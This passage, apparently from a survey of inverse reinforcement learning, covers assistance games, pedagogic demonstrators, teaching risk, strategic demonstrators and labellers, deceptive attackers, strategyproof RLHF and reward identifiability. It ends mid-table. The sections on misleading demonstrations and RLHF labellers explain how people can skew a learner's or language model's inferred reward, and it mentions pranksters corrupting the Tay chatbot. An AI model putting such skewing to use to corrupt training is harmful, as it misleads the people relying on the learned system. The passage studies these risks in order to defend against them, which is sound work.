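In most of the methods so far, the demonstrators act as though the learner weren't watching. Someone who knows a robot is learning from them, and who will benefit if it learns well, may act differently. For example, a person making coffee might open the cupboard with the spare supplies just to show the robot where they are.

### One reward, known to one player

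*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a reward that depends on a parameter θ known only to the human. The robot starts with a prior over θ, and each player sees the states and the other's actions. The model has a single human, so it doesn't cover several humans with conflicting aims.

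The robot tries to maximise the human's reward without acquiring the human's tastes. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her some, but not start wanting coffee itself. The human teaches and the robot learns because both earn more reward when the robot knows θ. The game has no separate reward for teaching or learning.

To find the best pair of policies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who doesn't know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "make bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". This turns the game into a single-agent problem with a hidden state, called a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). Only θ is hidden, so the robot can play optimally by tracking the current state and its posterior over θ, without remembering the whole history. The solution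 describes what the two players could achieve if they agreed on their policies beforehand, which a real person and a robot usually can't do.

### Why expert behaviour can be a poor lesson

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the human's best demonstration is not always to act as if alone. In their example, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot's prior over θ is uniform between 0 and 1.

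Suppose θ is 0.49. If the human ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each item instead, hers are worth 1, but the robot infers that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own items but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

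With this robot, the human does best by making one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. A human acting alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. A robot that assumes she is acting alone therefore infers a slightly wrong reward from her demonstration, but still chooses the right policy.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared expert and instructive demonstrations in a simulated gridworld. For the first half of each run, the human steered the robot, starting from the middle of the grid. The robot used maximum entropy IRL to infer a reward, then started from a random square and acted alone. The reward was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each strongest around a known point on the grid. The researchers tested both kinds of demonstration on 500 random sets of weights.

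The expert demonstrator maximised its own reward. The instructive one chose the path τ that maximised

θ · φ(τ) − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) are the path's feature counts, φ_θ are the average counts the robot would expect from a demonstrator with the true θ, and η sets how much the demonstrator values teaching. In one example, the expert went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The instructive demonstrator visited both areas of high reward.

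| Measure | Better demonstration |
|---|---|
| Regret of the robot's policy | Instructive |
| Distance between recovered and true rewards | Instructive |
| Mismatch between the paths the two rewards predict | Instructive |

All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001), though the paper shows their sizes only in a chart. The advantage in the last two measures was larger with 3 features than with 10, probably because a short path gives little information about ten weights. Regret was lowest when the robot assumed a moderate amount of noise. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from a path, and one that assumes perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many rewards for which the same path is optimal.

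The robot's inference method in this experiment did not assume that the demonstrator was teaching. The demonstrator was a program that used the robot's inference method to plan its path. People may not know how a robot learns, so the results are better evidence of what good teaching could achieve than of what people would do.

### What a literal learner makes of a detour

A learner that mistakes a lesson for ordinary behaviour can also go wrong. Suppose the courier wants to show that the bridge is safe, so it steps onto the bridge, turns back, steps on again and then delivers the parcel. The learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational courier with β = 1 and considers two rewards, the true one and one that adds 2 for each step onto the bridge. This trip multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong reward by 2.4, because a courier that enjoyed the bridge would be much more likely to turn back. If the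 learner considered only the true reward, it would have to treat the detour as a mistake, and if it were also estimating β, it would conclude that the courier was careless.

Ho and colleagues replace the usual likelihood with one for a demonstrator who chooses trajectories by what an observer would infer from them:

P_showing(j | R) = P_observing(R | j)^α / Σ_j′ P_observing(R | j′)^α

P_observing(R | j) is the probability an observer would assign to reward R after seeing trajectory j, if the observer assumed j was ordinary behaviour. A larger α means the demonstrator chooses the most informative trajectories more consistently.

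*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses the example of a person who can walk to a goal over grass or pavement. The pavement is always allowed, and the robot has to work out whether the grass is too. If it is, a *literal* demonstrator, who just wants to reach the goal, takes either route with equal probability. A *pedagogic* demonstrator walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. Ho and colleagues' formula gives this choice a probability of 75% when α = 1 and 96% when α = 3, if the robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is allowed.

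Suppose the robot sees the person take the pavement. A *literal learner*, which assumes a literal demonstrator, raises its probability that the grass is forbidden from 1/2 to 2/3. A *pragmatic learner*, which assumes a pedagogic demonstrator who always uses the grass when it can, becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. If the person was literal, that certainty is unjustified, because a literal person sometimes takes the pavement by chance even when the grass is allowed.

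### Mistaking one kind of demonstrator for the other

The reward lost to each mistake depends on what the robot does next. Say that crossing the grass gains 4 if it is allowed and loses 4 if it isn't, going round scores 0, and asking permission first subtracts 1. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal learner asks and the pragmatic learner goes round. After seeing the person on the grass, both cross.

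| Learner | Demonstrator | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Pedagogic | 2 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 1.5 |
| Literal | Literal | 1.25 |
| Pragmatic | Literal | 1 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order, apart from possible ties, in every game where human and robot share a payoff. The proof has three steps:

1. The pragmatic learner is the best response to a pedagogic demonstrator, so the first pair does at least as well as the second.
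2. The pedagogic demonstrator adapts its behaviour to a literal learner, so the second pair does at least as well as the third.
3. The literal learner is the best response to a literal demonstrator, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth.

The two mismatched pairs, the second and the fourth, differ because a pedagogic demonstrator designs its lesson for a literal learner, which therefore benefits even if it doesn't notice the teaching. A literal demonstrator makes no such adjustment for a pragmatic learner.

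The theorem doesn't imply that a learner should always be literal. In the grass example, a pragmatic learner earns more on average than a literal one if more than a third of demonstrators are pedagogic. The theorem also assumes that people who try to teach a literal learner do at least as well as they would without trying.

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, in which 60 people moved through grids with a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or deducted 2 points, which made eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. The others also earned money for the points of a second person, who would learn which colours were safe by watching them. These teachers visited more of the safe colours and often walked over safe tiles several times.

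Pragmatic learners paired with literal people identified the reward least accurately, as the theorem predicts. But even with people who were trying to teach, literal learners did best, although their lead over pragmatic learners wasn't statistically significant. The test suited literal learners in one respect, because no candidate reward gave a coloured tile a positive value. A literal learner therefore couldn't mistake repeated visits to one for a preference, as it could with the courier.

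The pragmatic learner did poorly partly because people differed. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did, and the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a 70–30 mixture, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. At 90% the pragmatic learner would still have been ahead, so the participants must have departed from the model in other ways too.

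Giving the pragmatic learner a mixture of the two models didn't help, even though the mixture predicted people's actions far better. Milli and Dragan point out that better prediction doesn't always lead to better inference. In their example with nine demonstrations, one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another does, yet gives less probability to the true rewards. The less predictive model is wrong mainly about how often an unmistakable demonstration occurs, which does no harm because the demonstration still identifies the reward.

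### The case for pragmatic learners

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* argues that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to correct it. In its example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One possible target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top, added in either order.

Suppose the human wants both blocks at the side, but the robot starts with only a 20% belief in that shape. She puts her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted the other shape would have done the same half the time, so its belief rises to just 1/3. It then puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the initial belief is b, the literal robot's belief after her move can't exceed

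2b / (1 + b)

however rational it thinks she is. The same formula gives the literal learner's 2/3 in the grass example, where b was 1/2. When b is below 1/3, nothing she does can stop the robot from building the wrong shape.

A pragmatic robot expects her to put her block on top if she wants the mixed shape, so it takes a block at the side as a clear signal that she wants the other shape. The signal doesn't reduce the reward, because the order of the blocks doesn't matter. The paper proves that a single round of this reasoning gives optimal play whenever each goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the reward. Its algorithm checks whether a game meets these conditions and, if so, computes the solution about as quickly as if the robot already knew the goal.

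However, this doesn't remove the risk that Milli and Dragan identified. If the robot's 20% belief matches how often people want both blocks at the side, a literal robot builds the right shape 80% of the time. A pragmatic robot always succeeds with people who use the signal, but only 60% of the time with people who place their blocks in a random order. The signal may also be hard for people to discover. It arises because the human expects a literal robot to make occasional mistakes, and as those mistakes become rarer, she is left with very little reason to prefer one order over the other. The paper tests simulated humans who reason as its model assumes, so it doesn't show how often real people would use the signal.

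### When teacher and learner see different features

Even a willing teacher may fail if the learner can't perceive what matters. A human driver may judge a road by features that a car's sensors don't pick up. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, define the *teaching risk* to measure this problem. Let w be the true feature weights, scaled to length 1, and let the matrix A turn the true features into the ones the learner sees. The teaching risk is

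ρ = max w · v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Each v is a change in feature counts that the learner can't see, and ρ is the largest effect such a change can have on the reward, relative to the size of the change. When ρ is 0, none of these changes affect the reward, and when ρ is 1, the learner can't see the reward at all.

The courier's weights are 10 for delivery and −4 for mud. For a learner that can't see mud, the teaching risk ρ is 4/√116, or about 0.37. It could match the courier's delivery count of 0.9 by crossing the field on 90% of mornings and never delivering on the rest, but it would earn 5.4 while the courier earns 9. Haug and colleagues prove that if a learner matches the demonstrator on the features it can see, its loss is at most ρ times the largest possible difference in feature counts, with the weights scaled to unit length. If the match is imperfect, the bound includes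 an extra term.

When teaching risk is high, an optimal demonstration can lead the learner to a bad policy. Haug and colleagues give the example of a row of five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. An optimal demonstrator goes to the right-hand end and moves between the last two cells. The learner could match what it sees by doing the same at the left-hand end, which is the worst possible policy. If the demonstrator instead moves between the middle cell and the one to its right, the worst matching policy is to move between the middle cell and the one to its left. The learner's long-run average reward is then −0.25 per step instead of −0.75.

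The teacher can also reduce the risk directly by giving the learner another feature, for instance by adding a sensor to a car. Haug and colleagues' method repeatedly adds whichever available feature reduces the teaching risk most. In 100 random gridworlds, it worked much better than adding features at random, and almost as well as simulating the learner's training with each possible feature, which took far longer. Learners often performed well even when the teaching risk was high, so the bound can be much too pessimistic.

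### From three recipes to 10⁴⁰⁰ buildings

The coordinator's problem grows quickly because each rule must specify an action for every possible θ. With three human actions and three possible recipes there are 27 rules, and with six recipes there are 729. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids searching through them. The human knows θ, so once the algorithm has a candidate plan for the robot, it can calculate her best reply directly. In a cooking game with three recipes, this cut the solution time from 394.5 seconds to 0.111 seconds. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory.

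The faster method also allows for a human who chooses noisily, such as a Boltzmann-rational one, as long as her action values account for the robot's future responses. In the cooking game, the optimal human made tomatoes if she wanted soup and did nothing if she wanted a sandwich. Doing nothing wasted a turn, but making an ingredient was more likely to confuse the robot.

Malik and colleagues also paired robots trained for this game with different simulated humans, using four recipes. The pair made the right meal more than 90% of the time when the human taught, even if the human was noisy. With humans who didn't teach, the figure was about 70% if they were rational and 40% if they weren't. As in Milli and Dragan's work, much of the benefit depended on the human teaching.

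In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) applied assistance games to a far larger problem than earlier studies, which had considered fewer than 20 goals. A person builds a house in a version of the computer game Minecraft, and an assistant has to help without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct block change earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

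Their method trains a neural network to predict both the finished house and the person's next action. The assistant then searches through possible sequences of actions, using these predictions in place of the unknown reward and human response. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did badly because it had to learn both to infer the goal and to act on it from the same noisy reward. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

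The assistant also needs a model of human behaviour for training. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, based partly on recordings of five people. The table shows four of the models. Lower prediction errors are better, and a good model should also build at about the same speed as people.

| Human model | Error in predicting people's actions | House completed after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
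| Roughly Boltzmann-rational, trained by PPO | 12.23 | 96% |
| Near-optimal, trained by AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% |
| Imitation of people | 1.89 | 17% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 44% |
| Real people | Not applicable | 42% |

Assistants trained with the first two models did worst when paired with other simulated humans. Laidlaw and colleagues used the fourth model for the final assistant. This model doesn't plan its actions to inform the assistant, but it may have copied some teaching, because half of the recordings came from people working with a human helper.

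With this simulated human, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 2.9% and reduced them only to 241. In a study with 16 real people, participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than when building alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others with the same error.

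These results measure how well the assistant helped, not how accurately it inferred each plan. They also don't test whether an explicit model of teaching would have helped, because none of the eight human models included one.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask whether a human and an assistant can learn to understand each other without agreeing on signals first. The human and assistant play many rounds, and the human's preference can change between rounds. In each round, the assistant sees the human's action, responds, and then sees the reward but not the preference.

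Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players that eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. Halving the average shortfall from the 63% takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the players start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies.

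The assistant can use any learning algorithm that adapts quickly enough to a changing partner. The human's role is more demanding, because she must work out a good joint plan from her past preferences, play her part in it and change it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The guarantee therefore applies to a human who follows the prescribed algorithm, and the assistant receives a reward signal that a learner in ordinary IRL doesn't have.

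## What if the demonstrator is trying to mislead?

In an assistance game with one human, the human and the robot share the same reward, so the human has no reason to mislead the robot about it. A demonstrator gains from misleading a learner only if she cares about what the learner will do later and the learner will pursue something other than her reward. This can happen when the learner serves several people who disagree, or when it is the demonstrator's opponent.

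Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, write a demonstrator's utility as a weighted sum:

U = α × (reward while demonstrating) + (1 − α) × (reward from the learner's later behaviour)

The weight α rises with the number of demonstrations a person gives and falls with the number of times the learner will act afterwards.

Suppose two flatmates each choose the temperature for a day, and a controller then uses the average of their settings. One likes 20°C, the other likes 22°C, and each loses 1 point for every degree away from their favourite. If both are honest, the controller settles on 21°C. The second flatmate can get 22°C by setting 24°C on her own day. She loses 2 points that day and saves 1 afterwards. If her own day has weight α and the period afterwards has weight 1 − α, misleading the controller benefits her when 2α < 1 − α, or α < 1/3.

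The first flatmate can reason in the same way. If the dial runs from 15°C to 25°C and α is below one third for both, they end up choosing opposite ends of it. The average is then 20°C, so the first flatmate gets exactly the temperature he wants, but only because his favourite is in the middle of the dial. A learner that assumed each setting was the flatmate's true preference would be wrong about both.

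### Demonstrations as votes

In a *multi-principal assistance game*, one robot acts for several people, usually to maximise their total reward. Each person's demonstration works like a vote on what the robot will do, so Fickinger and colleagues apply two of Allan Gibbard's theorems from voting theory. The theorems concern *straightforward* procedures, in which everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

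Gibbard's 1973 theorem shows that if people can have any preferences, a straightforward procedure that doesn't use chance must either limit the possible outcomes to two or let one person decide. His 1978 theorem allows chance, but this adds only lotteries between rules of these two kinds, including rules that let one person choose from a menu of lotteries. Fickinger and colleagues show that the same limits apply to learning from demonstrations when α is small enough.

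The problem can go away if each person's preferences have a single peak. Suppose a third flatmate moves in, and each of the three gets steadily less comfortable as the temperature moves away from their favourite. If the controller uses the middle of the three settings instead of the average, nobody gains by exaggerating. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, doubt that this helps much with demonstrations, because real rewards often have several peaks.

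The first paper also tested whether a person could gain by misleading maximum entropy IRL. The method is vulnerable because it matches feature counts averaged over all demonstrations, much as the controller averages the settings. In the test, two people each gave a robot one trajectory of 40 steps on a grid of 30 squares. The robot pooled the trajectories, inferred a single reward and acted on it.

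The reward depended on three features, and the second person's weights were 0.9, 1 and 0. Assuming the first person demonstrated honestly, the researchers looked for the second person's best trajectory, counting both her own reward and the robot's later behaviour. The second person did best by demonstrating her true preference when the first person wanted only the first feature. But when the first person wanted only the third feature, which was worth nothing to the second, she did better with a trajectory that didn't maximise her own reward.

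The difference probably arose because she valued the first feature almost as much as her favourite, so a robot that partly pursued it still served her well. The result shows that the procedure isn't straightforward, since her best demonstration depended on her partner's. But she knew her partner's trajectory and how the robot would learn, which a real demonstrator might not. The follow-up proves that a computer can find such a trajectory efficiently, so a learner can't rely on the calculation being too hard.

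### When lying is expensive

Someone who demonstrates a false preference has to live with the result for a while, whereas a voter in an ordinary election loses nothing by casting a false vote. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this can remove the demonstrator's incentive to lie. Suppose that rewards are whole numbers and that nothing the learner does can be worth more than M to anyone. A person who gives a less rewarding demonstration than they could then loses at least 1 and can gain at most M later. If the demonstration counts more than M times as much as the learner's behaviour, nobody gains by giving a worse one, whatever rule the learner uses. A person with two equally good ways to demonstrate can still choose between them strategically.

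A smaller penalty also helps. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people voting on three options, with ties broken at random and each person's rewards adding up to 1. Suppose one person's rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and one of the others votes for her second choice and the other for her third. If she votes honestly, the vote is a three-way tie and she gets 1/3 on average, but if she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4.

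Now suppose that when she votes for an option, she also experiences it once, with equal weight. She gets 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 if she votes honestly and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 if she lies. The share of all possible rewards for which lying can ever benefit her falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

The *bandit mechanism* from the first paper uses repetition to increase the reward a person gives up by misleading the robot. Each person controls the robot for T turns, choosing from the same options each time and receiving the reward for every choice. The robot sees the choices but not the rewards. It treats the option each person chose most often as that person's vote, then picks the option with the most votes.

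To change her vote, a person must choose something other than her favourite at least half the time. If her favourite is worth at least ε more than any other option, this loses her at least εT/2. The robot's final choice can gain her at most C, the largest possible reward. Lying therefore can't pay if

T > 2C/ε

With C = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, more than ten turns each are enough to make the procedure straightforward, even though it has no dictator and can have more than two outcomes. It avoids Gibbard's limits because people care about the votes themselves as well as the result.

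The guarantee is weakest for people who are almost indifferent. If ε is 0.01, each person needs more than 100 turns. The guarantee also assumes that the robot acts only once after the demonstrations. If the robot acted a thousand times, the same argument would require a thousand times as many turns. The guarantee therefore offers little protection when a system learns from a few demonstrations and then operates for years.

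Honest demonstrations may also leave out information the learner needs. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would ever choose it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a second mechanism in which the robot carries out a person's choice only the first time she makes it. She then has reason to choose the options in order from best to worst, which reveals her full ranking. The ratio of the best possible total reward to the mechanism's average total grows no faster than about √(K log K), where K is the number of options.

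In the follow-up's gridworld, the strategic person became honest, and total reward rose, once the weight on her own demonstration reached about 100. The calculation measured her interest in the robot's behaviour by a squared difference in feature counts, which isn't on the same scale as reward, so this weight doesn't mean that demonstrations must matter 100 times as much as deployment.

Fickinger and colleagues compare these results with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from its conversations there. Pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, because offensive messages would have had consequences for the senders.

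### An opponent with a secret goal

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies a learner whose demonstrator is an opponent. An attacker and a defender play a zero-sum Markov game, and only the attacker knows its goal θ, which determines the reward. The defender, who is the learner, starts with a prior over the possible goals and sees the states and the attacker's actions, but no rewards. Unlike in ordinary IRL, the defender must act while still learning.

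If the defender knew the attacker's strategy π, it could update its belief b by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) = π(a | s, θ) b(θ) / Σ_θ′ π(a | s, θ′) b(θ′)

An attacker can keep this belief from changing by acting the same way whatever its goal is. Suppose only one of the ranger's two sites has animals, and only the poacher knows which. The ranger initially thinks the two are equally likely, and an unguarded trip to the right site earns the poacher 1. If the poacher always goes to the right site, it earns 1/2 on average on the first day and nothing afterwards, because the ranger then knows where to stand guard. If the poacher picks a site at random each day, the ranger never learns anything and the poacher earns 1/4 a day on average. Over ten days, hiding the goal earns 2.5 instead of 0.5.

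To find the attacker's strategy, Zhang and colleagues calculate the value of each combination of state and belief:

v(s, b) = max_π min_δ E[r + γ v(s′, b′)]

Here δ is the defender's policy for the current step. The attacker chooses an action for each possible goal, considering both the immediate reward and what the action will reveal. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the method solves the problem at a sample of them and estimates the values in between.

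The defender can't use this formula because it doesn't know the attacker's strategy, which it needs to update b. Zhang and colleagues instead compute the defender's policy from a second game, the *dual game*, in which the attacker chooses its own goal at the start and receives a bonus that depends on the choice. The defender keeps a list of these bonuses, one for each possible goal, in place of a belief, and updates it after each step using only the attacker's action and the new state. A defender that plays well in the dual game also plays an equilibrium policy in the original one.

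Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a thief and a guard who each choose between a museum and a gallery in two rounds. Old records show that the thief valued the gallery twice as much as the museum, but the preference has since reversed. A trip to the museum is now worth 2/3 to the thief and a trip to the gallery 1/3, and either is worth half as much if the guard is there. If the guard relies on the records, he stays at the gallery, so the thief goes to the museum twice and earns 4/3. If he ignores them, he picks a place at random in the first round, sees the thief at the museum and goes there in the second, which reduces the thief's earnings to 5/6 on average.

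However, the thief in this comparison never tries to deceive anyone. If both visits count equally, the thief can do better against the second guard by going to the gallery first, because the guard will then go there for the second visit. The table adds this option, along with a guard who expects such tricks and goes to the thief's last location with a probability of only 7/8.

| Guard | Thief visits museum twice | Thief visits gallery, then museum |
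|---|---|---|
| Relies on old records | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Always follows the first visit | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Follows the first visit 7 times in 8 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The cautious guard does slightly worse against an honest thief, but a thief gains nothing by deceiving it. Most of its improvement over the first guard comes from learning during the game, and much less from anticipating deception.

The main experiment has the same limitation. It simulated cyberattacks on random networks of 6 to 10 nodes, with 20 networks of each size and ten possible goals for the attacker. The attacker earned less against the new method's defender than against a second defender that relied on a goal inferred from earlier attacks. The paper plots the difference but doesn't tabulate it. That second defender's information was usually out of date, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from modelling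 deception. A better comparison would have been a defender that kept learning during the game but assumed that the attacker was sincere.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the defender gained from learning during the game because an attacker must eventually stop deceiving and pursue its real goal. More generally, an agent can hide what drives its choices by performing somewhat worse. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) show this in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for an agent that hides its budget limit from an observer who already knows its reward.

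Many newer methods still assume that the demonstrator is sincere. In the repeated leader–follower games that Bergerault and colleagues study, the leader's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds. But this guarantee assumes the follower always responds to the current policy according to its true reward. A follower who knew the leader was learning might accept a worse result early on to mislead the leader.

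### Lying in comparisons

Recent work on strategic feedback has concentrated on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train language models on people's preferences. In RLHF, labellers compare pairs of outputs, and the learner infers a reward from their choices. Unlike a demonstrator, who can be deterred from misleading the learner by the consequences of her own actions, a labeller doesn't have to live with the output she picks.

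*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a labeller can exploit this. A learning method is *strategyproof* if answering honestly is best for each labeller, whatever the others do. In the paper's example, the learner estimates two labellers' rewards and picks the option with the higher total.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
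| First labeller's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second labeller's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| First labeller's reported reward | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first labeller raises her reward from 0.5 to 0.75 by answering comparisons as though she disliked a feature of option A that she doesn't care about. In the worst case, one strategic labeller can reduce everyone's total reward from nearly the maximum to almost nothing.

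Making the method strategyproof can also reduce the total value to the labellers. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's theorems to prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total. For example, a dictatorship always picks one labeller's favourite option, which may be worthless to everyone else, even when her second choice is worth almost as much to her and is everyone else's favourite.

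To do better, they restrict the problem. Their method estimates each labeller's feature weights separately and takes the median for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. Exaggerating a weight doesn't move the median, just as exaggerating a preferred temperature doesn't move the middle setting on the thermostat.

The method requires that the learner can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The courier's problem doesn't meet this condition, because avoiding the mud delays the delivery. If the condition holds and the comparisons cover enough of the possible policies, the most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per labeller, so quadrupling n halves it.

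The policy's total reward approaches the best possible as the number of labellers grows, as long as each labeller also answers many more comparisons. But this depends on the median weights being close to the average. If two labellers give a feature a weight of 1 and a third gives it −5, the median is 1 and the average is −1, so the method would pursue the feature even though it does more harm than good overall.

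Other methods pool everyone's comparisons without estimating a separate reward for each person. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that this can amount to a *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another. A labeller can then help her favourite by marking down its closest rival, even if she likes the rival.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) finds a case in which pooled RLHF is strategyproof. The paper assumes that rewards are linear in known features, labellers answer without noise, and the questions in training are distributed like those in deployment. The trained model also chooses between two answers at random, with probabilities that reflect the votes, instead of always picking the winner. Each vote then shifts the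 model slightly towards the answer the labeller votes for, so lying only hurts her.

When honest labellers choose noisily, others again have an incentive to mislead. If honest labellers choose a mildly preferred answer only 60% of the time, someone who always chooses it has more influence than they do.

When everyone labels the same share of each kind of question, the noise-free method is equivalent to a *random dictatorship*, which answers each question as a randomly chosen person would. This rule ignores how strongly people feel, so a majority with a weak preference can outweigh a minority with a very strong one, and in the worst case the rule loses almost all of the achievable benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss was limited in four sets of real preferences, about kidney allocation, food donations, language model answers and trolley problems. In the kidney and food data,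 people disagreed mostly about how much each factor mattered, not about which direction was better. These tests measure how much benefit is lost by using a strategyproof rule and don't show how often labellers would actually lie.

Another option is to pay demonstrators to be honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that reward honest answers to subjective questions even when nobody can check the answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they are often impractical.

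None of these guarantees applies directly to demonstrations. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' setting, each labeller receives a fixed set of pairs, so she can give false answers but can't choose the pairs. A demonstrator, however, chooses which states to visit and can mislead the learner by avoiding the informative ones.

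## Does behaviour determine the reward when the model is right?

An honest demonstrator's behaviour may also fit many rewards, even if the learner has the correct behaviour model and has watched long enough to know the exact probability of every action. Which rewards fit depends on the behaviour model, and whether their differences matter depends on what the learner does next.

### One demonstrator in one environment

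Skalse and Abate work out exactly which rewards are indistinguishable under the three standard behaviour models. Two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour only if they differ by potential shaping, by how they spread the same average reward over an action's possible next states, or by both. The entropy-maximising model leaves the same ambiguity. Both results assume the learner knows β or α; otherwise the reward's scale is ambiguous too.

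These differences don't change which of two policies earns more. If the learner acts in the same environment as the demonstrator and uses the same discount factor, every reward that fits the behaviour ranks all policies correctly.

An optimal demonstrator reveals less about the reward than a Boltzmann-rational one. If the courier always takes the bridge, any mud penalty above 1 explains its behaviour, and the learner might settle on 400. This does no harm if the learner can use the bridge too. But a delivery robot too heavy for the bridge must either take the field, which is really worth 6, or go back and forth without delivering, which is worth 0. With a penalty of 400, the robot would never deliver anything. A Boltzmann-rational courier's occasional trips across the field would have shown how bad the mud was.

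Even the guarantee that the recovered reward leads to an optimal policy holds only if the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time and the learner knows that it does. Otherwise, a courier who always takes the bridge may be choosing between equally good routes, and a reward of zero everywhere fits this behaviour as well as the true reward does.

### Small changes that undo the guarantee

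Rewards that all fit the demonstrations can lead to very different behaviour once the environment changes. Suppose the gate at the far end of the bridge starts to stick, so that the courier stays where it is on one attempt in a hundred. The gate never stuck during the demonstrations, so a reward of −1,000 for staying in place there fits them perfectly. A learner with that reward would cross the field to avoid the gate and lose about 3.

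Skalse and Abate's result about slightly different transition probabilities also holds for slightly different discount factors, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The terms added by shaping cancel only if the learner uses the same discount factor as the demonstrator.

For example, a potential of −300 at the bridge changes the courier's rewards as follows.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
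|---|---|---|
| Across the field | 6 | 6 |
| Onto the bridge | 0 | −270 |
| From the bridge to the house | 10 | 310 |
| From the bridge back to the fork | 0 | 300 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the bridge path is worth 9 under both rewards. With a factor of 0.89, it is worth 8.9 under the true reward but only 5.9 under the shaped one, so a learner using the shaped reward crosses the field.

Both examples need enormous rewards to explain the delivery of a parcel worth 10. Most people would find such rewards implausible, but the courier's behaviour doesn't rule them out.

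### What equilibrium play reveals

In a game, the ambiguity can matter even if the rules stay the same, because the other players may change what they do. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) describes the feasible reward set for players in a Nash equilibrium and illustrates it with the Stag Hunt.

Suppose the learner sees both hunters go after stag every day. Nash equilibrium requires only that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other keeps hunting stag, which gives one inequality for each hunter. Neither inequality involves a hunter's payoffs when the partner hunts hare, so those payoffs can be any numbers. The table shows one hunter's payoffs in the earlier version of the game and in two of Freihaut and Ramponi's feasible alternatives. The other hunter's payoffs mirror them.

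| | True game | First alternative | Second alternative |
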